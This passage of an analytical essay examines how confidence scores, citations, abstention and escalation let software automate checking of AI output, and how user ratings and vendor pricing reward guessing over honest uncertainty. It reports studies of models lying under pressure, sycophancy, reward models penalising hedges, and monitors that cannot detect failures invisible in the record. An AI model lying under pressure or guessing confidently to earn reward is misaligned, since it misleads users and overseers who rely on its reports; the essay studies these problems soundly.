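But a system can also use its confidence before it settles on an answer. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for doing this. In one, a model works through a problem several times and takes a vote among its answers, weighted by its confidence in each. Suppose three attempts give 2026 as the year a contract ends, with confidences of 30%, 40% and 30%, and two give 2027, with 90% and 80%. The answer by simple majority is 2026, but by weighted vote it is 2027, by 1.7 to 1.0. If the more confident answers are more likely to be correct, weighting the votes raises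 the success rate. Another method spends more computation on the steps where the model is least certain, and reportedly improved accuracy while using less than half the computation.

A weighted vote depends on discrimination between attempts at the same question. Better discrimination, which saved the analyst's company $4,000, can therefore also make the system itself more accurate. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which methods with good overall calibration often discriminated poorly between such attempts.

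### Confidence scores without a reader

Selective automation directly tests the second premise. Suppose the company will let dates into the calendar without review only if at most 5% of them are wrong. It can't automate anything with the flat system. The sorting system's confidence score discriminates, so the company can let the 800 confident dates through and send only the other 200 to the analyst.

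In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) measured how much work different confidence scores would let a model automate. They put 10,705 questions to Gemma 2 2B, a very small open model. Nearly all the questions came with a passage containing the answer, and the model got 81% right. For each type of score, they looked for a threshold above which at least 95% of answers were right. They then repeated this on six sets of questions not used in training, where the model got 65% right.

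| Source of the score | Calibration error (ECE) | AUC | Answers automated at 95% accuracy | The same, on new question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Best classifier that reads only the text | 0.30 | 0.80 | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| The model's later judgement of its own answer | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
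| Confidence the model states with its answer | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two scores with the lowest calibration error allowed almost no automation, because their values clustered near the model's average accuracy. The best score was poorly calibrated, but a simple rescaling cut its calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing the order of the answers. Automation, like the analyst's choice of what to check, depends mostly on discrimination, which is how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

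The best score would also help a reviewer see most of the errors while reading well under half of the answers. Out of every thousand answers, about 620 would take effect without review, and about 31 of those would be wrong. The reviewer would get the other 380, of which 43% would be wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

These results come from a single small model, and a larger one might judge its own answers much better. The fall from 62.1% to 20.7% on new questions is a more general concern, because it happened even though Alves and Vermeersch used the correct answers to choose the new thresholds. When they kept the threshold at 0.5, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that when tasks change, a system that relies on its confidence may commit too early or defer unnecessarily.

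Software can use confidence scores for other decisions as well, even if nobody ever sees the scores. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies a cost threshold to content moderation, where the system either accepts a model's verdict or sends the case to a person. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tests using confidence to decide whether a small model should use a tool or answer from memory. When the decision was based on the model's stated confidence, reducing tool calls from about one per task to about one every two tasks lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 82.4%. A signal from the model's internal activity gave higher accuracy with fewer calls at a comparable setting.

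### Abstention as a way to hand over work

An agent that abstains can pass the task to a person. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count this as successful behaviour if the agent's reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. The handoff keeps a person involved, but it also makes it practical to let the agent work alone the rest of the time.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested when eight models act on their own predictions and when they escalate to a person. The models predicted real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers considered a comment toxic. By Chow's rule, if an error is four times as bad as escalating, a model should act only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

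The researchers told the models how likely a prediction was to be correct, but at first didn't say how bad a mistake would be compared with escalating. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or escalate when the prediction had about a 53% chance of being correct, and GPT-5-nano when it had about a 91% chance. Either threshold could be right, depending on how bad a mistake is compared with escalating, but a company that swapped one model for the other could unintentionally change how many decisions reach its staff.

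GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1% when it was told that an error was four times as bad as escalating and was allowed to reason for longer. Training worked even better for DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who taught Qwen3.5-9B to calculate the expected loss from acting. It then made almost no mistakes, even on a type of decision it hadn't been trained on. But they were giving it a figure for its accuracy. Without one, the model made up its own and chose correctly about 84% of the time. The training had taught it to use an estimate of its reliability, which is easier than producing a good one.

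### Automated judges in place of readers

Models can read citations and reasoning, though these may seem to need a human reader more than confidence scores do. Researchers already rely on models for this. Xu and colleagues used a model to audit Google's overviews, and human reviewers almost always agreed with the verdicts they checked. In the prover-verifier games, a small model scored the solutions, and people also found the resulting solutions easier to judge.

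The company could have a second model check each date against the clause cited beside it and add the date to the calendar if they match. Precise citations would help this model check faster and more accurately, as they do the analyst.

An automated judge that sees only the date and the clause will still miss an amendment in another folder. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two runs of a system leave identical records but only one has gone wrong, no monitor that reads only the record can be right about both. More monitors reading the same record don't help. This is an argument for a checker with outside information, and that checker could be a model with access to the other folder. Li and colleagues reserve for people the job of setting and revising the standards that the checks apply.

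A judge may also miss the same errors that the system misses. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1%, but if they miss the same errors, the second check adds nothing. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

A more capable model isn't necessarily better at every part of judging other AI systems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined 20 models on R-Judge, a test of whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. General knowledge correlated at 0.76 with the models' F1 scores, but at only 0.16 with their specificity, the share of safe records they correctly passed. A judge with low specificity flags a lot of harmless work, so people have to review it or learn to ignore the flags. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), researchers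 who use models as judges also commonly assume, without checking, that the judges' confidence is calibrated.

The second premise is more plausible for the way a system presents its evidence. A person benefits from a sidebar that sets each extract beside the sentence it supports, and from a first-person hedge that makes her more careful. A program gains little from either, because it can compare the texts directly and read the confidence score as a number. Work on displays therefore favours oversight more than work on the underlying evidence does, though some displays, such as the words shaded red in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, made people more trusting without making them more accurate.

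### Do these properties improve with capability anyway?

The third premise matters because there is little reason to fund separate work on a property that improves whenever models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined this for a wide range of safety tests. It combined models' results on 12 capability tests into one score and measured how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by that score. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

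TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2% with capability among chat models, so it mostly measured capability. Resistance to sycophancy, the habit of repeating the user's preferred answer, had a correlation of −66.8%. The result for calibration depended on the measure. Brier scores had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure close to the ECE had a correlation of only 20.1%.

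The gap arises because a Brier score, like the Princeton group's predictability score, also improves when a model is right more often. A developer could therefore present a better Brier score as progress on calibration when only accuracy had improved. Ren and colleagues call this kind of claim "safetywashing".

Developers have long since replaced those models. In the newer ones that Rabanser and colleagues tested, calibration generally improved with model size and over time. They suspect that developers now train for calibration, but can't confirm this because the companies don't publish their methods. If they are right, calibration didn't improve simply because the models became more capable.

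*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better. The most accurate model did not have the best calibration score, even though the test used Brier scores, which favour accurate models. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had an average confidence of 83.8% and was right 83.8% of the time, while the confidence of Gemini 3.1 Pro and several other strong models was badly saturated. But the same Claude model was consistently underconfident in *ConfidenceBench*, so good calibration on one test may not carry over to another.

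Honesty under pressure seems to depend even less on capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares what models say they believe when asked plainly with what they state when they have a reason to lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation knew more facts but tended to be less honest (the correlation between training computation and honesty was −59.9%). These models are now old, and lying under pressure is a different failure from poor calibration. Model size also did not predict when the agents in *Act or Escalate?* would hand over a decision.

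All these correlations come from small groups of models and could change as researchers add more. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the correlation between general knowledge and specificity was 0.85 for the first nine models but 0.16 for all 20.

The third premise also requires that developers can improve a property without making the model more capable in general. There is some evidence that they can. A training method in *The Illusion of Certainty* modestly reduced the calibration error of a model for chemistry questions, from 0.157 to 0.141, with no loss of accuracy. Developers can also teach a model to escalate separately from general capability, but they can then use escalation to run agents with less supervision, so the argument fails even if the third premise is true.

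### What keeps a person in control

A defender of work on these properties could reply that how a system is deployed matters more than the properties themselves. The same 60% score, produced by the same development work, can appear beside a date for the analyst to read or go to software that decides whether she sees the date.

Selective automation can also let people keep control over outputs they don't normally see. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people review some of the high-confidence answers, both to detect changes in the data and to retrain the confidence score. Lonkar proposes stricter rules for financial documents. The company sets limits on errors and on how much its staff can review, then chooses a threshold on one set of documents and tests it on another. If no threshold meets both limits, the system may not run unattended, and the company may not relax the threshold after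 seeing the test errors. The company would also measure how often reviewers accept known machine errors, which would reveal a reviewer who approves everything, and how often they change correct answers. Nobody has yet tried the whole procedure.

The power to reverse an output matters as well. If the calendar waits a week before it sends a termination notice, the analyst can correct a date that has already taken effect. Li and colleagues recommend checks before any irreversible action, and give a formula for spacing the others. Suppose each step of an agent's work has at least a probability p of being right if the earlier steps were right, and the company wants at least a probability t that every step since the last check is right. The largest number of steps between checks is

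ln t / ln p, rounded down.

If the chance that every step between checks is right must be at least 90% (t = 90%), an agent that gets 95% of steps right can take 2 steps between checks. At 99% it can take 10, and at 99.9% it can take 105. A company can use the formula to decide when a person should check the agent's work, but the formula also allows a more reliable agent to work alone for longer.

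Automation may also free people to spend more time on hard cases. If the company still spent the $12,000 needed to check all thousand dates, the analyst could spend $60 worth of time on each of the 200 doubtful ones instead of $12. She might also find it easier to stay alert when 40% of the dates she checks are wrong than when 10% are. But the company may prefer to save the money, and sometimes it would lose little by doing so. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) simulated systems that send only the ambiguous cases to people, and found that beyond a certain point extra review brought little benefit. The loss of practice that Bainbridge described would matter most on hard cases.

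The argument for separating the two groups therefore fails as it stands, mainly because software can use most of what helps a person judge. A weaker version still holds, which is that better discrimination leaves a useful role for a person, even though it makes her unnecessary for most of the work. Suppose again that the company accepts at most 5% errors among unseen dates. If the flat system improves until only 5% of its dates are wrong, the company can automate all thousand. If the developer improves discrimination instead, the company can automate 800, but the analyst still sees the 200 that contain most of the errors.

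That role shrinks when she couldn't do the task herself. If the contracts are in Portuguese and she doesn't read it, she can't use a quoted clause to check the date, but a model still can. She can use a confidence score to decide which contracts to send to a translator but, as in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, it won't help her find a better answer herself. Reasoning helps if checking it is much easier than doing the task, as with the path through a maze. Otherwise she has to rely on the system's success rate or on another checker.

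The table compares the five properties on these points.

| Property | Does it help a person judge? | Can a machine use it in the person's place? | Does it still help when the person could not do the task? | Does it improve with capability alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success rate | Little: it shows how many errors to expect, but not where | It needs no reader at all | Yes, since fewer answers are wrong | Yes |
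| Expressed uncertainty | Yes, if it discriminates and she can check the doubtful answers | Yes, to accept, escalate or call a tool | Partly: it shows which answers to send to an expert | Calibration often improves, discrimination inconsistently |
| Citation support | Yes, if she opens the source | Yes, if the judge can read the source | Only if she can understand the source | Not reliably: Google's overviews became more accurate but harder to verify in Oumi's tests |
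| Legible, contestable, verifiable reasoning | Sometimes, though it can also make wrong answers convincing | Yes, with a verifier model or a proof checker | Only if checking is easier than doing the task | Not reliably: training only for correct answers can make reasoning unreadable |
| Abstention | It prevents reliance on a wrong answer, but can hide a useful one | Yes, as a trigger for escalation | Yes, by telling her to look elsewhere | Not reliably: larger models did little better on AbstentionBench |

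## What users say they want and what they reward

The analyst can tell the contract system's developer what she wants in an interview, by rating each answer, or by picking the better of two answers. Her responses may conflict. In the interview, she might complain about wrong dates, but then give her lowest ratings to the blanks that keep wrong dates out of the calendar. The conflict matters because developers also use ratings and choices to train models.

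### What people say worries them

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed about AI by a version of Claude. Within a week, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports that unreliability was the most common concern. It came up in 26.7% of interviews, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%.

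The unreliability category combines hallucinations, inaccuracy, fake citations and the burden of verification. It includes both people who want a model that makes no mistakes, so they can stop checking, and people who want working citations, so they can check faster. One American complained that an assistant that "sounds sure but is often wrong" creates a permanent "fact-check tax". Either fewer errors or accurate confidence scores would reduce the checking. The figure shows that errors bother many people, but not which remedy they want.

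Other answers are mixed on whether people want to check AI's work. Asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, the largest group (18.8%) wanted it to handle routine tasks so they could concentrate on more valuable work. Half of all respondents mentioned saving time as a benefit. These people might well prefer not to check. But 21.9% worried about losing human autonomy, a category that includes AI making decisions without oversight. None of the nine categories of wishes was about checking an AI's work, though the question gave people little reason to mention features like citations.

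The sample consists of active Claude users, so it leaves out people who gave up on AI because of its mistakes. Claude sorted the answers into categories, and the results depend on how it did so. A second analysis counted any substantial mention of unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and the share rose to 37%. About four-fifths of those people had experienced the problem themselves. Respondents raised 2.3 concerns on average, and for many, unreliability was not the main one.

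*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 599 American adults about AI systems that decline to answer. Participants mostly agreed that refusing is more ethical than risking false information (an average of 4.1 out of 5) and that it is reassuring when an AI acknowledges its limits instead of guessing (3.7). They were neutral about whether they would rather get some answer than none (3.0). The paper labels the first two statements as reverse-coded, so this reading assumes that it reports their averages before reversal. If so, people approve in principle of AI declining to answer.

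### Rating right answers, wrong answers and refusals

Of these 599 people, 478 had just rated actual refusals and disliked them. All the participants had read 18 questions, such as whether tap water is safe to drink and what happens if you swallow gum, with AI replies. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the replies in advance, including a correct answer and a deliberately false one for each question.

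One group never saw a refusal. The other four groups saw two or four refusals, with or without a reason. When given, the reason was that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. Half of the remaining answers were right and half were hallucinations. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5, and at the end rated the whole system on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness.

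| Group | Right answers | Hallucinations | Refusals | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.35 |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.30 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.32 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.21 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.22 |

People were most satisfied with right answers, then with hallucinations, and least satisfied with refusals. The hallucinations hadn't completely fooled them, since they rated hallucinations about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with about 3.9 for right answers. Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable when there were two refusals, but with four the improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

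In this experiment, people rated the answers of a system that sometimes admitted ignorance about as accurate as those of a system that never refused. People were right to rate them similarly, because half of the answers were false in every group. A real system that declined the questions it was likely to get wrong would deserve more trust when it did answer, but users would need some way to know it was doing this.

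Nahar and colleagues conclude that users may prefer an incorrect answer to none. Their ratings support a weaker claim, since participants didn't know which answers were false. An answer that seems about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy may well be true, and it gives the reader something to look up, which a refusal doesn't. People also expect an AI to answer the kinds of questions the study used, so a refusal to say whether tap water is safe looks more like a fault than caution. The analyst might be more forgiving if the system declined to give an end date because an amendment was missing from the folder.

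People gave each refusal a very low score, but their ratings of the whole system did not differ significantly between the groups. The exception was people who strongly dislike uncertainty, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. They were also worse at telling right answers from hallucinations, so a developer who tried to please them would give more guesses to people who are less able to spot the wrong ones.

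How a developer collects ratings therefore affects what it learns about abstention. Refusals look very harmful if it asks users for a rating after every reply, but almost harmless if it asks at the end of the session, at least when refusals make up no more than four replies in 18.

### Choosing between two answers with citations

Unlike satisfaction ratings, the votes in *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compare two answers. People put their own questions to two anonymous AI systems with web search and voted for the better answer. The researchers gathered 12,652 votes on 13 models between 18 March and 8 May 2025.

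They analysed the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a score and predicts the chance that A beats B from the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If two scores are equal, each side has a 50% chance of winning. The researchers then added differences between the two answers, such as length and number of citations, to see which were associated with winning. A positive coefficient means voters tended to choose the answer with more of that feature.

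| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Chance of winning with a one-unit lead |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Citations that support their claim | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claim | 0.273 | 56.8% |

The last column shows the formula's result for two otherwise equally good answers when one leads by one unit on the study's normalised scale. Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as many extra votes as supporting ones. This fits the evidence that few people open the sources and that links raise trust whether or not they are good.

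The figures for supporting and irrelevant citations come from only about 800 conversations, in which another model compared the claims with the cited pages. They are also correlations, and voters may have preferred answers with more irrelevant citations because those answers covered more of the question. An experimenter could test this by adding irrelevant links to one of two identical answers and asking people to choose between them.

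Voters responded to more than the number of citations. Models that reasoned before answering generally did better than similar models that didn't, even though they cited fewer sources, and the top three won over 60% of their contests on average. People were less likely to vote for answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest this is because its articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date for questions about recent news. In a check of 100 votes, experts agreed with the user's choice 68% of the time when neither called a tie. That is better than the 50% expected by chance, but low enough that voters could often be rewarding the wrong things.

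### Do raters penalise hedging?

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty, which teaches models to sound confident. The measured bias is smaller than the paper suggests.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined four sets of preference data, one of them synthetic, that developers had used to train an open-source reward model. Each entry contained a chosen answer and a rejected one. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen answers and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, hedged answers won 9% less often than plain statements and 8% less often than emphatic ones, such as those beginning "I'm sure".

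Emphatic expressions of confidence were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95%) than in the chosen ones (2.72%). Raters liked plain statements best, such as "The answer is A".

Readers, though, take a plain statement as confident. In an experiment in the same paper, 25 people saw the beginnings of answers to trivia questions and decided whether to rely on them or look the answer up. They relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. A model that learns to drop both kinds of phrase will still sound sure of everything.

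The comparison can't show that raters disliked hedging itself. Models may hedge more on questions they are less likely to answer correctly, so some hedged answers probably lost because they were vague or wrong. The data are also several years old, and developers may have since changed what they ask raters to look for. In a fairer test, raters would see the same answer with and without a hedge, and half of them would be told whether it was correct.

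### How a preference becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict human judgements and supplies the reward. When raters choose between pairs of answers, developers commonly train this model with the Bradley–Terry formula, adjusting its scores to predict the raters' choices as well as possible.

Suppose the analyst compares "28 February 2027" with "Probably 28 February 2027, but I can't find the renewal letter", and picks the first because it is shorter. The reward model is trained on her choice, without the information that she never opened the contract or that somebody had renewed it. If many raters make similar choices, the reward model may learn to give a lower score to any answer containing "probably", even when the uncertainty is justified.

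The reward model can also exaggerate a mild preference. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested the open-source reward model on answers about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the formula, the 5.89-point gap means that a plain statement should beat a hedged one 99.7% of the time, far more often than it did in the raters' actual choices. The test was artificial because it scored only opening phrases such as "I think it's", with no answer after them. But the models the paper examined had changed in the same direction. Versions of GPT-3 without this training hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases, and the version with it did the reverse.

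The refusal experiment shows how strong the incentive could be if a developer used satisfaction ratings directly as the reward. In the group that saw two refusals without a reason, right answers earned 3.75, hallucinations 2.98 and refusals 1.23. An answer with a probability p of being right would therefore earn, on average,

2.98 + 0.77p.

That is more than the 1.23 for a refusal without a reason, even when p is zero, so the model would do best by never declining. Adding a reason raises a refusal's rating to 1.91, which is still too low. For the model to decline whenever it was less than 75% sure, people would have to rate refusals about 3.56, nearly as high as a right answer. Benchmarks that score only accuracy also encourage guessing, but they score an answer that is certain to be wrong no higher than "I don't know", whereas these ratings would score it more than twice as high.

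Real training doesn't have to work this way. Paid raters follow instructions that ordinary users never see, and a developer can combine their judgements with rewards for verified answers or for stating confidence honestly. The calculation applies only to the part of the reward that depends on how satisfied people feel right after reading.

### Can people learn to like honest uncertainty?

A more recent study is weaker evidence that raters like hedging than it first appears to be. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to state their confidence in each sentence as a number. Another model then rewrote the answers, replacing the numbers with phrases that suited the reader. People preferred the results to those of an earlier method 98% of the time for both variety and naturalness,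 95% for helpfulness and 96% for how well they suited the context.

Both methods produced hedged answers, however, and the earlier one tended to repeat the same phrases. The raters never chose between a hedged answer and a confident one. They were also instructed to ignore correctness and to count an expression of uncertainty as helpful if it helps the user decide how much to rely on the answer. The study therefore shows that people strongly prefer good hedging to clumsy hedging.

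Some of the penalty in older preference data may have been for awkward or repetitive hedges, which developers can fix. The instructions also suggest asking raters a different question. If the developer asks the analyst which answer she likes better, she may choose the bare date. She is much more likely to choose the reply that mentions the missing renewal letter when asked which answer would better help her decide whether to open the contract.

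Liu and colleagues also trained the models' confidence without relying on human approval. They asked the model the same question many times and measured how consistent its answers were. They then rewarded the model more when its stated confidence matched that consistency, with further rewards for being correct and for giving higher confidence to correct answers. On their main measure, where 1 is a perfect match between stated and internal confidence, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84, and its accuracy did not fall. GPT-5 scored 0.61 even with instructions designed to help.

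Raters can't bias a reward like this by preferring confident language. But a model that makes the same mistake every time will still report high confidence in it. Whatever method a developer uses, customers who dislike the result may leave. In Kim, Liao and colleagues' medical experiment, first-person hedges improved people's answers but also made them less inclined to use the system.

### Stakes, expertise and finding out too late

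People with more to lose from a mistake seem to notice unreliability more. In Anthropic's interviews, people working in law, finance, government and healthcare mentioned it at nearly twice the average rate, and nearly half of the lawyers had come across it themselves. Lawyers were also the most likely to say that AI had helped them make better decisions. The errors had evidently not driven them away, although any lawyers who had given up on Claude wouldn't have been in the sample.

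The refusal experiment used general questions, and the answers had no consequences for the people rating them. Nahar and colleagues argue that developers of clinical, legal and security tools shouldn't make them refuse less often just because users are dissatisfied, since a hallucination can do far more harm in those fields. That is a sensible reason to give the ratings less weight, but it doesn't show that lawyers or other professionals would rate a refusal above a doubtful answer.

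Experts' ratings should be more informative, because experts can recognise some wrong answers at once. A tax lawyer can mark down an answer that cites an invented rule, while her client may be satisfied with it. But even an expert can't recognise every error by reading, as with the missing amendments.

The best evidence on feedback comes from three further experiments in *Relying on the Unreliable*, each with 25 people. They answered 50 questions about capital cities with help from an AI called Marvin. In each round they could look up the answer for no points or rely on Marvin's, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong. They learned the result straight away.

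In the first experiment, Marvin was emphatic when right and hedged when wrong. People learned this quickly, and after about 20 rounds they relied on 99% of the emphatic answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. Nobody asked them whether they liked the hedges, but the hedges were useful because they helped people tell when to look things up.

In the other two experiments, Marvin's wording was misleading for five of the first 20 answers and reliable for the remaining 30. When the five answers were right but hedged, participants averaged 66% in the early rounds and 98% in the later ones, a full recovery. When the five were wrong but emphatic, participants averaged 76% early on and only 86% later, so false confidence did more lasting damage than needless doubt. The groups were small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, so the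 sizes of these differences are uncertain.

A developer that looks only at immediate ratings would get the opposite impression. Users object to needless hedges right away, and to false confidence only later, if they discover the error. Marvin's users found out within seconds, but the analyst may find out about a wrong date only a year later, when nobody will connect it with the high rating she gave the answer.

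The developer could narrow this gap by counting only ratings of dates that the analyst has checked against the contract. A confident mistake would then usually score badly, and a blank with a good explanation might score well. But ratings of unchecked dates cost the developer almost nothing, while each check in the earlier example takes $12 of the analyst's time, which her employer pays for.

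## What organisations buy and what the law requires

The analyst's employer chooses the contract system, and it can ask a developer for more than she can express in a rating. It could require in its tender that every date come with the clause behind it, and reject any system that leaves the clauses out. It could also try the system on its own contracts, time how long she takes to find an error, and make payment depend on the result.

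Four signs suggest that an organisation wants a property for its own sake: it names the property in its purchasing criteria, measures it in its own trials, pays for it or writes it into contracts, and rejects products that lack it. Buyers can name a property without spending anything on it, so payments and rejected products are better evidence than stated criteria.

### What buyers tell surveys

Many surveys of corporate AI buyers come from firms with a stake in the market. *Your enterprise customers don’t know how to buy AI* (Yen, 2026) reports a survey of 123 senior managers and executives. Yen founded a venture firm that invests in business AI, and wrote the article as advice to start-ups. The respondents wanted AI that carries out multi-step work from start to finish, and complained about tools that make a recommendation and wait for a person. They also had almost no tolerance for errors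 in finance, legal work and compliance, and compared AI to a capable intern who needs oversight.

A manager could hold all these views at once, wanting an agent to work alone on routine support tickets but under supervision on contracts. The article doesn't break the answers down by task, so we can't tell how often this happens. It does report that roughly 70% of these buyers had no measure of AI's impact, so few could tell whether a product had reduced errors. One of the few concrete results Yen gives is that a company deflected 38% of its support tickets. Deflection normally means the customer never reached a member of staff, so the figure measures autonomy and may count a customer who left with a wrong answer as a success.

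The Hoffman Agency, a public relations firm, surveyed 450 technology buyers in Britain, the United States, France and Germany (Salivio, 2026, *Enterprise AI buyers increase spending but demand proof*). Of these, 78% said many AI companies make claims that are hard to verify or compare. A transparent explanation of how a supplier's products work was the factor that most often raised buyers' confidence in the supplier, chosen by 46%.

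That may not be demand for legible reasoning, since a salesperson can explain how a product works before anyone has used it. The explanation wouldn't tell the analyst why the system chose 28 February 2027 for a particular contract. Similarly, 16% said that their organisations abandon deals when a supplier's claims are hard to verify, but the evidence they lack may well be about accuracy. A supplier that proved a 95% success rate and offered no citations might satisfy these buyers completely.

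Trials could reveal more, since buyers can choose what to measure. Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying*, which draws on the analyst firm's survey of nearly 18,000 business buyers, reports that over 60% had bought some kind of trial, and that just over a third planned to move to the full version with the same provider. Trials evidently do prevent some sales. But the survey covers business purchases in general, and Forrester's summary does not include what the buyers measured.

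Surveys about using AI to research purchases don't show what buyers require of the AI products they buy. In one such survey, by Gartner (2026), 69% of 645 business buyers preferred to validate AI-generated insights with a sales representative. Only 45% of the buyers said they had used generative AI in a recent purchase, mainly to gather information about suppliers and products.

### What teams do when they deploy agents

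*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about behaviour from interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. It is the source of the earlier figures that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes and that 74% of teams rely on human evaluation. Respondents could skip questions, so the first figure is based on 60 answers and the second on only 31.

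Of the 20 teams interviewed, 17 used a proprietary model. Engineers typically tried the most powerful models available to them and chose based on results on their own task. They considered the cost of running a model negligible compared with the cost of the experts whose work it supported. A developer selling to such teams can therefore win the sale with a higher success rate, even at a higher price.

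The teams themselves built most of their support for checking. Some had a second model score its confidence in each response, then sent the low-confidence cases to experts, along with a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Alves and Vermeersch recommend much the same approach, selective automation with spot checks. One of the teams using it runs an agent that prepares clinicians' requests for insurance approval. These organisations value discrimination enough to spend engineering time on it, but the company that sold them the underlying model would see only that they had picked the most capable one.

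Teams also limited the damage an agent could do. One agent writes bug reports for engineers and can't change the live system. Another proposes fixes that engineers approve before anything runs. Others work in a sandbox, a closed-off copy of the system, and their changes must pass automatic checks before leaving it. Such limits reduce L, the loss from an uncaught error, and so reduce the need to check. If the analyst's company cut the loss from a wrong date from $100 to $20, a $5 check that catches 80% of errors would be worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 31%, up from 6.25%.

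Whether this human involvement lasts depends on why the teams want it. Asked why they built an agent, 80% named productivity, 72% named fewer hours of human work, and only 12% named reducing risk. When they ranked their development challenges, 38% put technical performance first, 17% compliance and 3% governance. Many seemed to keep people involved because they had no other way to find errors. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test questions with known answers. Mistakes by an AI agent that handles insurance may become apparent only when a patient's approval is late or money is lost.

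Pan and colleagues think that human involvement could endure as a deliberate design choice. Their data also fit a less encouraging possibility, that teams that keep reviewers because they lack a test set will drop the reviewers once they have one. We can't tell from this sample which will happen. It came largely from conferences and the researchers' own contacts, and data collection ended in November 2025, so teams using newer models may already allow longer runs.

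### Paying for each resolved case

Some sellers of customer service AI now charge for results. Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions by chat, email or phone, cost $0.99 per "outcome" in September 2026. The most familiar outcome is a resolution, meaning the customer asks for no more help after Fin's last answer. If Fin simply passes the conversation to the company's staff, the company pays nothing.

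This pricing appeals to buyers because they don't pay for conversations that plainly failed, and it gives the seller a reason to improve the agent. But the fee is for work completed without a person, and a customer who stops asking may not have received the right answer.

Suppose Fin is unsure about 200 conversations and would get half of them right. If it answers them all, 100 customers get what they need. Of the other 100, perhaps 60 ask for more help and reach a member of staff, while 40 give up. Under the published definition, the company would owe $138.60 for 140 resolutions, including $39.60 for the customers who gave up. If Fin had passed all 200 conversations to staff, its vendor would have earned nothing.

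The seller might earn $0.99 if Fin answers and earns nothing if it abstains, so the seller always has an incentive to let Fin guess. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive in tests that score only accuracy, and their remedy of penalising wrong answers would work here too. If the seller had to pay the customer $2.97, three times its fee, for each wrong answer instead of collecting the fee, it would gain from answers only when Fin's chance of being right was above 75%. Somebody would have to find the wrong answers, perhaps by reviewing a sample and scaling up the penalty to account for those outside it. Fin's published prices include no such term, though a large customer could try to negotiate one.

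The incentive has limits. A company can cancel if it notices that customers are angry, and it controls which topics the agent handles. Fin also charges $0.99 for completing a procedure that the company has set up to end in a handoff, such as collecting the details of a complaint before a person decides it. These terms therefore let the company pay for planned human involvement, but not for a handoff that Fin makes because it can't answer.

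Reviewing answers before they go out would also undo much of the saving. If an employee costs $30 an hour, two minutes of review costs $1, which is about what Fin itself costs.

The same seller offers Copilot for companies that want to keep their staff in charge. It suggests answers to support workers, drawing on the company's own content, and costs $35 per user per month, the price of about 35 resolutions. Because the price depends on the number of users, it would be the same whether a suggestion took ten seconds or two minutes to check. A buyer might still choose a version that was quicker to check, and a trial that timed the staff would reveal the difference.

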